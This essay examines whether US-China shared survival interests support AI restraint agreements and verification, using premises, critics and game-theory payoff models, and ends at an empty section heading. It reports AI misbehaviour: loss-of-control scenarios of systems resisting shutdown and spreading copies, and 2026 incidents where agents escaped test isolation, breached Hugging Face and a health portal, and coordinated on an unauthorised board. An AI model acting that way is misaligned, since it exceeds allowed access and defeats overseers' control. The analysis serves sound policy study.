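# Shared national interests as a basis for international AI agreements and verification

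## What does it mean for states to share an interest in restraining AI?

International agreements on artificial intelligence are commitments between governments about how they, and the companies under their laws, will build and use AI systems. Proposals range from an emergency hotline between governments to a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI research. Nearly all of them meet the same objection, which is that the two countries whose participation matters most, the United States and China, are rivals that distrust each other and have opposed political systems. A common reply is that rivals can agree to limit AI without trusting or resembling each other, because every state wants to survive and some kinds of AI could destroy any of them. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, writes in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*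 (2026) that a "shared instinct for self-preservation" could bring strategic rivals to negotiate.

According to the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months. Chinese state media prefer to compare performance. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the performance difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, which is compatible with a lag of some months.

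### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year can be well behind it the next. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). People who design agreements are interested in it because large amounts require chips, buildings and electricity, which are harder to hide than ideas. The United States and China are the two leading countries, but according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

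Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) concede in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the field has no agreed definition. President Trump dislikes the term "AI", and his administration now calls the whole technology "super intelligence", or SI. In their accounts of the same September announcement, the White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council of an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). An American official who speaks of managing superintelligence may therefore mean any AI system. The argument from survival uses the older, narrower sense of the word, and concerns in particular loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

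A national interest is whatever a government treats as necessary or valuable for its state, from survival to trade advantage. Roussel and colleagues sort these interests into survival, prosperity and position in the international system. A minimal interest is one that a state has whatever its politics. Norway and North Korea, for example, both have an interest in continuing to exist and in avoiding catastrophe on their own territory.

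Regime survival, meaning the rulers' hold on power, can diverge from the survival of the state or its people. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) warn that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war. Either choice could seem sensible to those leaders and be terrible for the country. An argument based on the survival of states therefore also has to account for the interests of their rulers.

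### Compatible interests

Suppose two hostile neighbours share a river, with a dam on the border. If the dam failed, the upstream state would lose the electricity it generates there, and the downstream state's towns would flood.

The two states have compatible interests, meaning that their aims differ but at least one outcome, a dam that holds, is better for each of them than the alternative. Identical interests would require them to agree on every question about the dam, and they quarrel over who pays for repairs and how much water to release in August. Nor do they have shared values, a common view of what is good or just. For example, one may be a theocracy and the other a republic.

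The argument about AI requires only compatible interests, as its more careful advocates say. Brundage and Werner hope for deals driven more by "shared interests" than by "shared values", and think a United States less devoted to a liberal world order might find such deals easier. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* describes the American-Soviet breakthroughs in Moscow under Nixon as the recognition of "a pool of shared interests amid an ocean of differences". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide", which is consistent with the argument.

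But a shared dislike of disaster is a weak basis for restraining AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, observes that no country benefits when AI incidents occur. That is true, but states may still take risks that make incidents more likely, just as many drivers speed even though no one benefits from car accidents.

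The dam example is also too favourable, because neither neighbour gains by weakening the dam. It would be closer to AI if each state could drill into its own half of the wall, every metre drilled yielded more electricity, and enough electricity would let one state conquer the other. Both would then want to drill, even though they would still want the dam to stand. Similarly, the AI technology that might escape control might also make its owner dominant. Brundage and Werner identify the same difficulty. They write that the two powers agree about human survival but disagree over relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival.

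### A ladder of possible agreements

"Restraining AI" covers agreements of very different weight. From the lightest to the heaviest:

1. Incident channel: a direct line on which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks.
2. Shared testing practice: governments exchange methods for examining advanced models before release.
3. Ban on particular uses: states may build the technology but promise not to use it for certain purposes, such as deciding on a nuclear launch without a human.
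4. Limit on training compute: no developer may train a model with more than an agreed number of FLOP.
5. Moratorium: states halt a defined kind of AI development, for a fixed time or until a condition is met.

The more demanding an agreement is, the more a state gives up by complying and the more it could gain by cheating. A government that stays silent on an incident channel leaves its rival roughly where it was before, but one that secretly breaks a compute limit might end up with the strongest AI in the world. Verification, which is how one party checks that another is complying, therefore matters little for the least demanding agreements and a great deal for the most demanding ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, makes assurance against secret AI projects one of its key aims.

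By November 2026 the United States and China had agreed, at least in words, to some of the more modest forms of cooperation. Bessent said they had agreed on an alert channel and were expected to exchange testing methods. He also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained that promise.

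The top two rungs overlap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a cap on the size of training runs as adjustable, from a mild slowdown to a full stop. Moratorium proposals also differ in how they begin and end. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in TIME, signatories would instead carry on as before until AI came too close to loss of control, then halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders. They would give up little by signing the treaty but a great deal once the halt began, so much would depend on who decided when to begin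 it. Barten assigns that decision to a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, and he includes China's.

### The argument in six premises

Advocates seldom set the whole argument out, and it has more parts than the appeal to survival suggests. In full it runs as follows.

1. Some AI development endangers every state, whatever its politics.
2. Each state therefore prefers common restraint both to a race and to winning one.
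3. Each can check the others at a price it will pay.
4. Differences in values and in strategic culture (the lasting beliefs and habits about force, threat and agreement that shape a state's security choices) leave that preference standing.
5. Governments believe the first premise and can carry an agreement at home.
6. Terms exist that no necessary party would refuse, a necessary party being a state whose absence would defeat the agreement.

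If all six hold, rival states can agree to restrain AI and verify compliance without trusting each other or sharing common values.

The "therefore" in premise 2 is open to question, because a government can accept that a race endangers everyone and still want to win it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, hold that both powers have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence, but they also quote a warning that "Better dead than Red" reasoning from the Cold War could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Premise 2 is also a stronger claim than it may look, since it ranks restraint above victory. If governments rank victory higher, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.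 But if they rank restraint highest, they may be in a trust dilemma, in which each will hold back as long as it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues use a formal model to argue that a moratorium serves a state's own interest once the expected harm from losing control is high enough relative to the prize.

Either of premises 1 and 5 can also be true without the other. Governments may ignore a real danger or fear something that turns out to be harmless, and in both cases their beliefs will determine whether they sign. Belief also affects how governments judge the burden in premise 3. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that signatories of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted international inspections they might otherwise have found too expensive or too intrusive, because they believed strongly in the danger. A government that was sceptical of the danger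 could find the same inspections unacceptable.

Not every agreement requires every premise to hold fully. An incident channel needs little more than a danger that both sides want to hear about early. A moratorium on superintelligence needs all six premises, because if any one fails, a necessary party could stay out or cheat. Greminger writes that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring rivals into talks, but he wants those talks to cover a light framework of common definitions, minimum safeguards and collective responses. Agreement on such a framework would be weak evidence that the same governments would stop training models.

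### Supporters and critics

Writers from varied backgrounds argue that the US and China share an interest in restraining AI. Barten, writing in the South China Morning Post after the tariff truce of 2025, called a conditional treaty "clearly in the interest of both" countries. He reasoned that each may refuse to regulate alone for fear of giving the other an advantage, and that a treaty is the classic solution to this problem. The Hong Kong-based philosopher Brian Wong makes a similar case in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), proposing joint risk assessment and wider academic collaboration. In testimony to a US House committee, Beall (2025) distinguished the race with China for economic and military advantage from a race toward superintelligence, which he saw as pitting humanity against its own creation. The distinction is useful, but it assumes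 that a government can tell which race it is running, even though the same chips and researchers serve both.

Critics object to different parts of the argument. *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responds to a bill from two American lawmakers to ban superintelligence. It argues that a US ban would give up large benefits and hand China a strategic advantage without removing the risks. The point about China is an objection to one country stopping alone, which the six premises do not recommend. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) also objects mainly to a unilateral halt, but its example also casts doubt on international agreements. The Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with their development, and if states can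 be expected to do the same with AI, premise 3 fails.

Some people who take the danger seriously reject Premise 2. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race precisely because superintelligence might be unsafe. With a healthy lead, he argued, Washington could use part of that lead to work on safety and then oversee an international regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not respond in the meantime, and that an American government in the lead would choose to use it that way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a future in which Washington defends its advantage in computing power with tighter export controls, and a state that values such an advantage will be slow to bargain it away. Trump rejects restraint more broadly. Greminger quotes him as saying that whoever wins the AI race is "probably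 going to win, period", and VOA reports that he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

Other writers doubt that countries should aim for an agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, argues that whether the two countries agree to do the same things matters far less than whether each gets better at making its own AI safe. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* goes further and suggests that the United States could slow down by itself. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow American work, so a slowdown by the leader would also slow its followers. The 2025 draft treaty is less optimistic, estimating that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. The two disagree partly about how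 fast Chinese developers would move with nobody ahead to copy, and partly because ChinaTalk considers a slowdown and the draft treaty a pause. A country that slows down may keep some of its lead, but one that stops will eventually lose it unless the others stop too.

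## Which dangers from AI would harm every state?

The first of the six premises is that some AI development endangers every state. But some of the dangers AI could pose would hurt only the losers of a contest. Rivals have most reason to bargain over a danger that would harm all of them, that none could profit from, and that none could escape by acting alone. A country needs no treaty about unsafe lifts because it can protect its people by inspecting lifts at home, but domestic inspections will not protect them from a virus released abroad.

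| Danger | Who suffers | Could one side gain? | Does one state's restraint protect the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Everyone, including the developer | Not from the disaster, but a state could gain by taking the risk and being lucky | Partly, since another developer could still cause it |
| Misuse by non-state groups | Potentially anyone, from an engineered disease; chosen victims, from a cyberattack | Not from a pandemic; possibly from a cyberattack on a rival | Very little, if similar models are available elsewhere |
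| War provoked by the race | The combatants first, then their neighbours and trading partners | A state might hope to gain from a limited strike, but not from nuclear war | Partly, since rivals have less reason to attack a state that has stopped |
| Accidents in military systems | The combatants and bystanders | Not from the accident; possibly from faster, automated forces | Yes, because it removes one possible source of accidents |
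| Concentration of power inside the winning state | That state's citizens, and officials who lose out | Yes, whoever controls the system | No, it mainly protects the state's own citizens |
| One state's dominance | Every state that it dominates | Yes, the dominant state and perhaps its allies | Yes, but the state that holds back may be dominated itself |

Governments' interests are closest on loss of control, engineered pandemics and accidental nuclear war. Their interests conflict on dominance, because one state may want the outcome its rival fears. Concentration of power creates more conflict between rulers and citizens than between countries.

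### Loss of control and misuse

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Rendall and colleagues warn that a system may therefore do what its trainers want during training and something else after release. It might be dangerous without being hostile, for example by consuming resources that people need. It would also have a reason to stop anyone switching it off, since that would defeat almost any goal it had. A superintelligence could spread copies of itself over the internet and then threaten every state, including the one that built it.

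Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a "public cost", one that threatens both the developer and its rival, whereas the benefits of winning safely go mainly to the winner. This combination encourages states to gamble. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so a government confident of winning could expect to benefit in the other 85 percent of cases, while the whole world would suffer from a failure.

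The 15 percent estimate is a judgement based on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. Nobody can measure the true probability. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

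People can misuse AI that is not superintelligent. Brundage and Werner argue that as American and Chinese AI advances, other people find it easier to replicate, and a rogue actor might use a language model adapted for biochemistry to invent a new pathogen. No government could count on its population escaping the resulting epidemic. Preventing cyberattacks is a less reliable common interest because attackers choose their victims, and a government may not mind much when criminals attack its rival. In either case, one country's restraint achieves little if the attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. Brundage and Werner doubt that anyone can eliminate the risk of misuse, but they think the United States and China would have a better chance of reducing it together.

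### War and military accidents

Governments can't measure a rival's AI as reliably as they can count its missiles. Rendall and colleagues worry that two states could therefore judge the balance of power differently and go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. A state might also fight because it feared falling behind permanently. Taiwan adds to the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. Brundage and Werner suggest that Chinese leaders who felt threatened by American AI might accelerate plans to invade the island.

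Rendall and colleagues also give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine either power bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over an activity that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if the rival's systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. However, leaders who dismiss superintelligence also have less reason to be careful with their own AI programmes.

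Military accidents could happen with much weaker AI. The Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system for nuclear retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, is a precedent for automating part of a launch decision. Rendall and colleagues think such automation might appeal to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground. An AI system might overlook something that a human officer would grasp, or an adversary might manipulate it. Every country benefits when a nuclear state keeps people in charge of launches, because one fewer system could start a war by mistake. But a general who expects enemy forces to react within seconds may be tempted not to wait for a human decision.

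### Dominance and the Manhattan Trap

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". An American official might see that superiority as lasting security, but a Chinese official would see it as what China needed to prevent. Countries with no chance of gaining it would probably prefer that nobody did. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told a discussion at the US Capitol in spring 2026 that it would be "frightening" if only a few countries and companies had the most powerful AI, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

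The hope of dominance, and the fear of a rival achieving it, are the main strategic reasons to race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, ask what else would follow if those hopes and fears were well founded. They grant the advocates of racing two assumptions:

1. Superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead so large that the developer could defeat any rival, even a nuclear-armed one.
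2. States are rational, understand this, and care above all about their own survival.

Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption. They argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to bring three dangers, and that a state would have to overcome all three to "win".

War is the earliest of these dangers. An advantage that large would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because otherwise the loser could still threaten to retaliate. China or Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence. Either might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might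 hide the project, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers' activities would probably give it away. Or its rivals might think they could win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Better security against spies would not solve the problem either, because rivals who could not keep up by stealing the research would have more reason to attack.

If the project survived, its owner might lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if AI could give a state a decisive advantage. A system that could overwhelm the armies of the great powers could also overwhelm the army of the state that built it. A decisive advantage would probably require very sudden progress, because a slowly growing lead would give rivals time to copy the work, steal it or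 attack. Control methods that worked on one system might then fail on a far more capable successor, with little time to develop new ones. A race would also encourage states to move resources from research on control to research on capabilities.

Finally, if the system stayed under control, the company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as over foreign armies, which would make a successful coup far more likely. Advocates of an American project say it would protect liberal democracy from authoritarian rule, but Katzke and Futerman reply that the project would have to be fast and secret, which would leave the public little say in how the system was used.

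This argument works well against people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage. It is weaker against someone who wants a general lead in AI for economic reasons, and Katzke and Futerman say that seeking such a lead need not involve a race to superintelligence. The danger to democracy also fits poorly with their second assumption. A state can survive a coup, so a government that cared only about the state's survival would have no reason to count domestic tyranny as a loss. A ruler who expected to control the system might even welcome it. The dangers of war and loss of control are therefore likely to persuade rulers more.

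The link to war is also open to question. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, winning the race would not bring a decisive advantage, which removes the main reason for both racing and a preventive attack. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

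### Would each government stop on its own?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that every country has a reason to stop developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), even without a treaty. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He believes developers are closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it, so he calls the competition a "suicide race" in which everyone loses if anyone builds AGI. He argues that a government that understood this would ban uncontrollable AGI at home for its own sake, much as it bans medicines that have not passed safety tests.

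On this argument, the desire to stay in power would give a government reason for caution even if it did not care about humanity or its own citizens. At a conference in Lisbon in November 2024, Tegmark said of China's leaders that "They like their power" and asked why they would let a Chinese company build something that would take it from them. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* reports that he expected the same of Washington.

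Tegmark would let each country continue at full speed with "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals such as finding new drugs or driving cars. AGI would have to meet numerical safety standards like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Because the possible harm is so great, the standards would cover its development as well as its sale. Once the United States and China had protected themselves from their own companies, they would worry about North Korea or some other country building AGI, and would press the rest of the world to sign a moratorium until somebody had solved the control problem.

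Whether self-interest alone would lead a government to accept a ban on AGI depends largely on how likely it thinks loss of control is. If AGI were certain to escape control, a rival's programme would be no reason to start one's own, since a second AGI would not protect anyone from the first. A government that offers to stop only if its rival stops thinks it has some chance of controlling the technology and does not want the rival to get there first. At the Capitol discussion, Tegmark put the risk of ending civilisation through completely unregulated AI at "a lot higher than 20%". A government that accepted a 20 percent risk but was more afraid of Chinese or American domination might still choose to race. To support a ban out of self-interest alone, it would have to think the risk was higher or see less value in winning.

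Neither the United States nor China had banned superintelligence by late 2026, although British and American legislators had begun to propose bans. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, whose nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for a prohibition, describes a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 as the first in the world to prohibit superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States. These proposals are not quite what Tegmark predicted, because their sponsors also want international agreements. Miotti insists that any American ban come with a policy to stop superintelligence everywhere else, because superintelligence built abroad would threaten Americans too.

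Asked about controls in July 2026, President Trump said he did not want restrictions that would leave the country "second to China" (Democracy Now!, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*). Tegmark's claim is about governments that understand the danger, so this reply does not refute it. But that condition makes the claim difficult to test, because Tegmark can say that any government that fails to act has not understood the danger.

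### Doubts about the danger

Tegmark's argument loses most of its urgency if AGI is impossible or very far away. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to an article by Miotti, calls the idea that machines will escape control and wipe out humanity a science-fiction trope with no basis in a realistic understanding of the technology. It argues that AI could much more plausibly save humanity, for example by helping to develop vaccines or prevent an asteroid strike. AI may bring these benefits and still be dangerous. Tegmark would also reply that controllable tools could deliver most of those benefits without AGI.

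Other critics ask who profits from the prediction. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, observes that companies investing in very large models constantly say AGI is close, which makes the present direction of AI seem inevitable. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, compares such talk to religious prophecies of the end times. In *AGI's ETA*, from NYU, the computer scientist Julian Togelius calls AGI a convenient fiction and worries more that society will hand over too much of its thinking to AI.

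These are good reasons to be wary of forecasts from people like Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who declared in late 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that humanity might lose control of it. But Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he also urged the whole industry to change course, which seems unlikely to help sell a product. A motive for exaggerating does not make a forecast false, and some people who give similar warnings have nothing to sell. Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the Capitol discussion that science offers no practical way to keep superintelligence safe. He also says that current AI processes information without understanding it, and he thinks that people who misunderstand its limits could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence.

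The most important doubt for relations between states is about how quickly AI would change economies and armies. Even a brilliant invention must be procured and produced before it has such effects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a well-known case for treating AI as a "normal technology" in roughly this sense. Katzke and Futerman accept the military implication that if AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up and none would gain a decisive advantage.

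Experts disagree about how fast AI will develop. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that experts' estimates have since become much earlier, and that many now expect AGI within a decade.

If the doubters are right, the dangers of superintelligent AI escaping control and of one state dominating the world are much smaller. Misuse and military accidents remain dangers, because neither requires superintelligence. States could also still go to war over an advantage that would never have materialised.

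### The incidents of 2026

Events in summer 2026 provide some evidence that does not depend on forecasts. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during tests of their hacking ability. They compromised some of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an AI research institute, found that roughly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports.

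According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also reached outside systems without authorisation.

The Australian case is the clearest example of harm crossing a border. Australia could have banned advanced AI development at home and still suffered the breach, because an American company had built the agent. The breach did not depend on Australia being an American ally, so a Chinese hospital or power station could be exposed in the same way. These incidents also show that a developer can fail to keep its agents within the limits it has set. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

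They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Tegmark himself said that the Hugging Face breach caused no enormous harm and called it a "canary in the coal mine". OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to test how well they could hack, so the breach is weak evidence of how often a publicly released product would do the same. The company could also still shut its models down, whereas in the feared catastrophe nobody could.

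Sceptics and those who fear loss of control can also interpret the agents' apparent motives differently. OpenAI said that its models were only trying to solve the test, and a Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported in July. A sceptic can take this as a description of software that pursued its task too far. For those who fear loss of control, the danger does not depend on malice, and an agent that breaks into another company's systems to do well in a test is a small example of what they describe. The independent evidence is also limited. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026) in August.

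Even so, the planned Chinese-American incident channel could handle breaches like these. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely reason for one government to notify the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

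## Does a shared interest in survival make restraint the rational choice?

Two governments can both believe that a race might kill everyone and still keep racing, each for fear of what the other will do. They can stop if premise 2 is true and each state prefers common restraint both to a race and to winning one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when a state would have that preference and what it would then do.

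### Two games

Suppose two states each choose to restrain their AI development or to race. For either of them there are four possible outcomes, and a letter stands for what each is worth to it:

- R: both restrain themselves.
- T: it races while its rival restrains itself.
- P: both race.
- S: it restrains itself while its rival races.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state's payoff is highest when it defects while the other cooperates (T), followed by mutual cooperation (R), mutual defection (P), and cooperating while the other defects (S). Gan (2026) assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that two powers considering a pause in frontier AI face this dilemma, and gives the outcomes illustrative values. In each cell below, State A's payoff comes first.

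| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains itself (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1.0, when each would have got 2.5 if both had restrained themselves. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise whether or not the other kept its own.

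In a trust dilemma, mutual restraint (R) is worth more than racing while the other side holds back (T), but mutual racing (P) is still worth more than holding back alone (S). Katzke and Futerman see the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma and illustrate it with different numbers.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

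Here A should restrain itself if B does, and race if B races. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. Either both states restrain themselves and get 10 each, or both race and get 1 each.

(Katzke and Futerman's own table has the two mixed outcomes the other way round, if the row player's payoff comes first as it usually does. A state that restrained itself alone would get 2 and one that raced alone would get 0, so restraint would be best whatever the rival did and there would be no dilemma. Their text says that a state should race if its rival races, and the table above follows the text.)

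### How much confidence restraint requires

A state in a trust dilemma has to decide how likely its rival is to hold back. Call that probability q. Restraint is then worth qR + (1 − q)S on average, and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Restraint is the better choice when

q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

A state loses P − S by holding back when its rival races, and R − T by racing when its rival holds back. With R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 1/9, so a state should hold back if it sees even a 12 percent chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman argue on these grounds that verification could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

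Another example in the same paper requires much more confidence. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence, and its leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If they hold back, they think there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. They consider those outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will therefore build, because building halves its risk of disaster, even though it knows that it is endangering humanity.

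An agreement would change that decision only if it made Washington more than 90 percent confident of Chinese restraint, compared with about 11 percent in the payoff table. The thresholds differ because a state that races alone loses most of what it could have had in the table, but faces only a 10 percent risk of disaster in the example. Katzke and Futerman believe that a real race would be much more dangerous than that, partly because it could start a war. If building carried a 50 percent risk of disaster, Washington would need to be only a little more than 50 percent confident.

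The example also assumes that the United States wants superintelligence only to stop China from getting it first. A government that wanted superintelligence for its own sake might build it even if it were certain that China would not.

### Is victory worth more than restraint?

Most of the dispute about premise 2 is therefore about whether T is greater than R. The following made-up numbers show how the answer can change. Suppose a state values its own safe victory at 1.25, mutual restraint at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.2 and catastrophe at 0. If both states race, each is equally likely to win.

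Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent if one state races and 40 percent if both do. Then:

- T = 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875
- S = 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- P = 0.6 × (1.25 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.435

Mutual restraint (1) is worth more to a state than racing alone (0.875), so this is a trust dilemma. Restraint is the rational choice if the state is at least about 70 percent confident that its rival will also hold back. That threshold is 0.295 / (0.125 + 0.295), where 0.125 is what the state loses by racing when its rival holds back, and 0.295 is what it loses by holding back when its rival races. Other risk values give very different results.

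| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | T | S | P | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1.125 | 0.18 | 0.58 | No level is enough (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 30% | 40% | 0.875 | 0.14 | 0.435 | About 70% |
| 60% | 70% | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.218 | About 22% |
| 30% | 90% | 0.875 | 0.14 | 0.073 | None, since restraint is always better |

With these values, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when the risk from a single racer passes 20 percent. Just above that point, restraint is rational only if a state is almost certain that its rival will also hold back. In the last row, a second racer makes catastrophe so likely that a state does better to lose the race than to join it. This resembles Tegmark's suicide race, in which states stop without a treaty.

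Two governments could agree on all the facts about AI and still be playing different games, because one values victory more. The rival's political system matters too, because it can change how a state values the rival's victory. If a state valued that victory at 0.6 instead of 0.2, the 70 percent in the second row would fall to about 52 percent.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, gives a general formula for the level of risk at which the race becomes a trust dilemma. If catastrophe is k times as bad as victory is good, both measured from a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 10 percent when k is 9 and 1 percent when k is 99. The post is a reply to a commentator, Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence could not work unless the risk was "well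 north of 50%". Ash would be right if k were 1, meaning that victory was as good as catastrophe was bad.

The post correctly says that an agreement is feasible, in game-theoretic terms, once the risk reaches the crossover, but at that point each state would have to be completely certain of the other's restraint. On the post's assumptions, with k at 9, the crossover is a risk of 10 percent. The confidence required falls to 63 percent at a risk of 15 percent, and to 44 percent at a risk of 20 percent.

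The reply also leaves Ash's main worry unresolved. He argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that kept its promise would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly succeeded. As the post points out, how bad it is to lose doesn't affect whether T exceeds R. But a worse loss lowers S, and the lower S is, the more confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

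Leopold Aschenbrenner has a better argument for thinking that T is high. He wrote in 2024 that if both governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they would also realise that economic and military predominance was at stake, so "breakout" from any agreement would be too tempting. If he is right, persuading officials that AI is extremely powerful could make them want it more, and the argument for restraint works only if they believe specifically that they could not control it. A reader of the LessWrong post added that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might see it as the difference between dying and living almost forever. The leader's personal interest would then differ from the state's.

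### Models of the race

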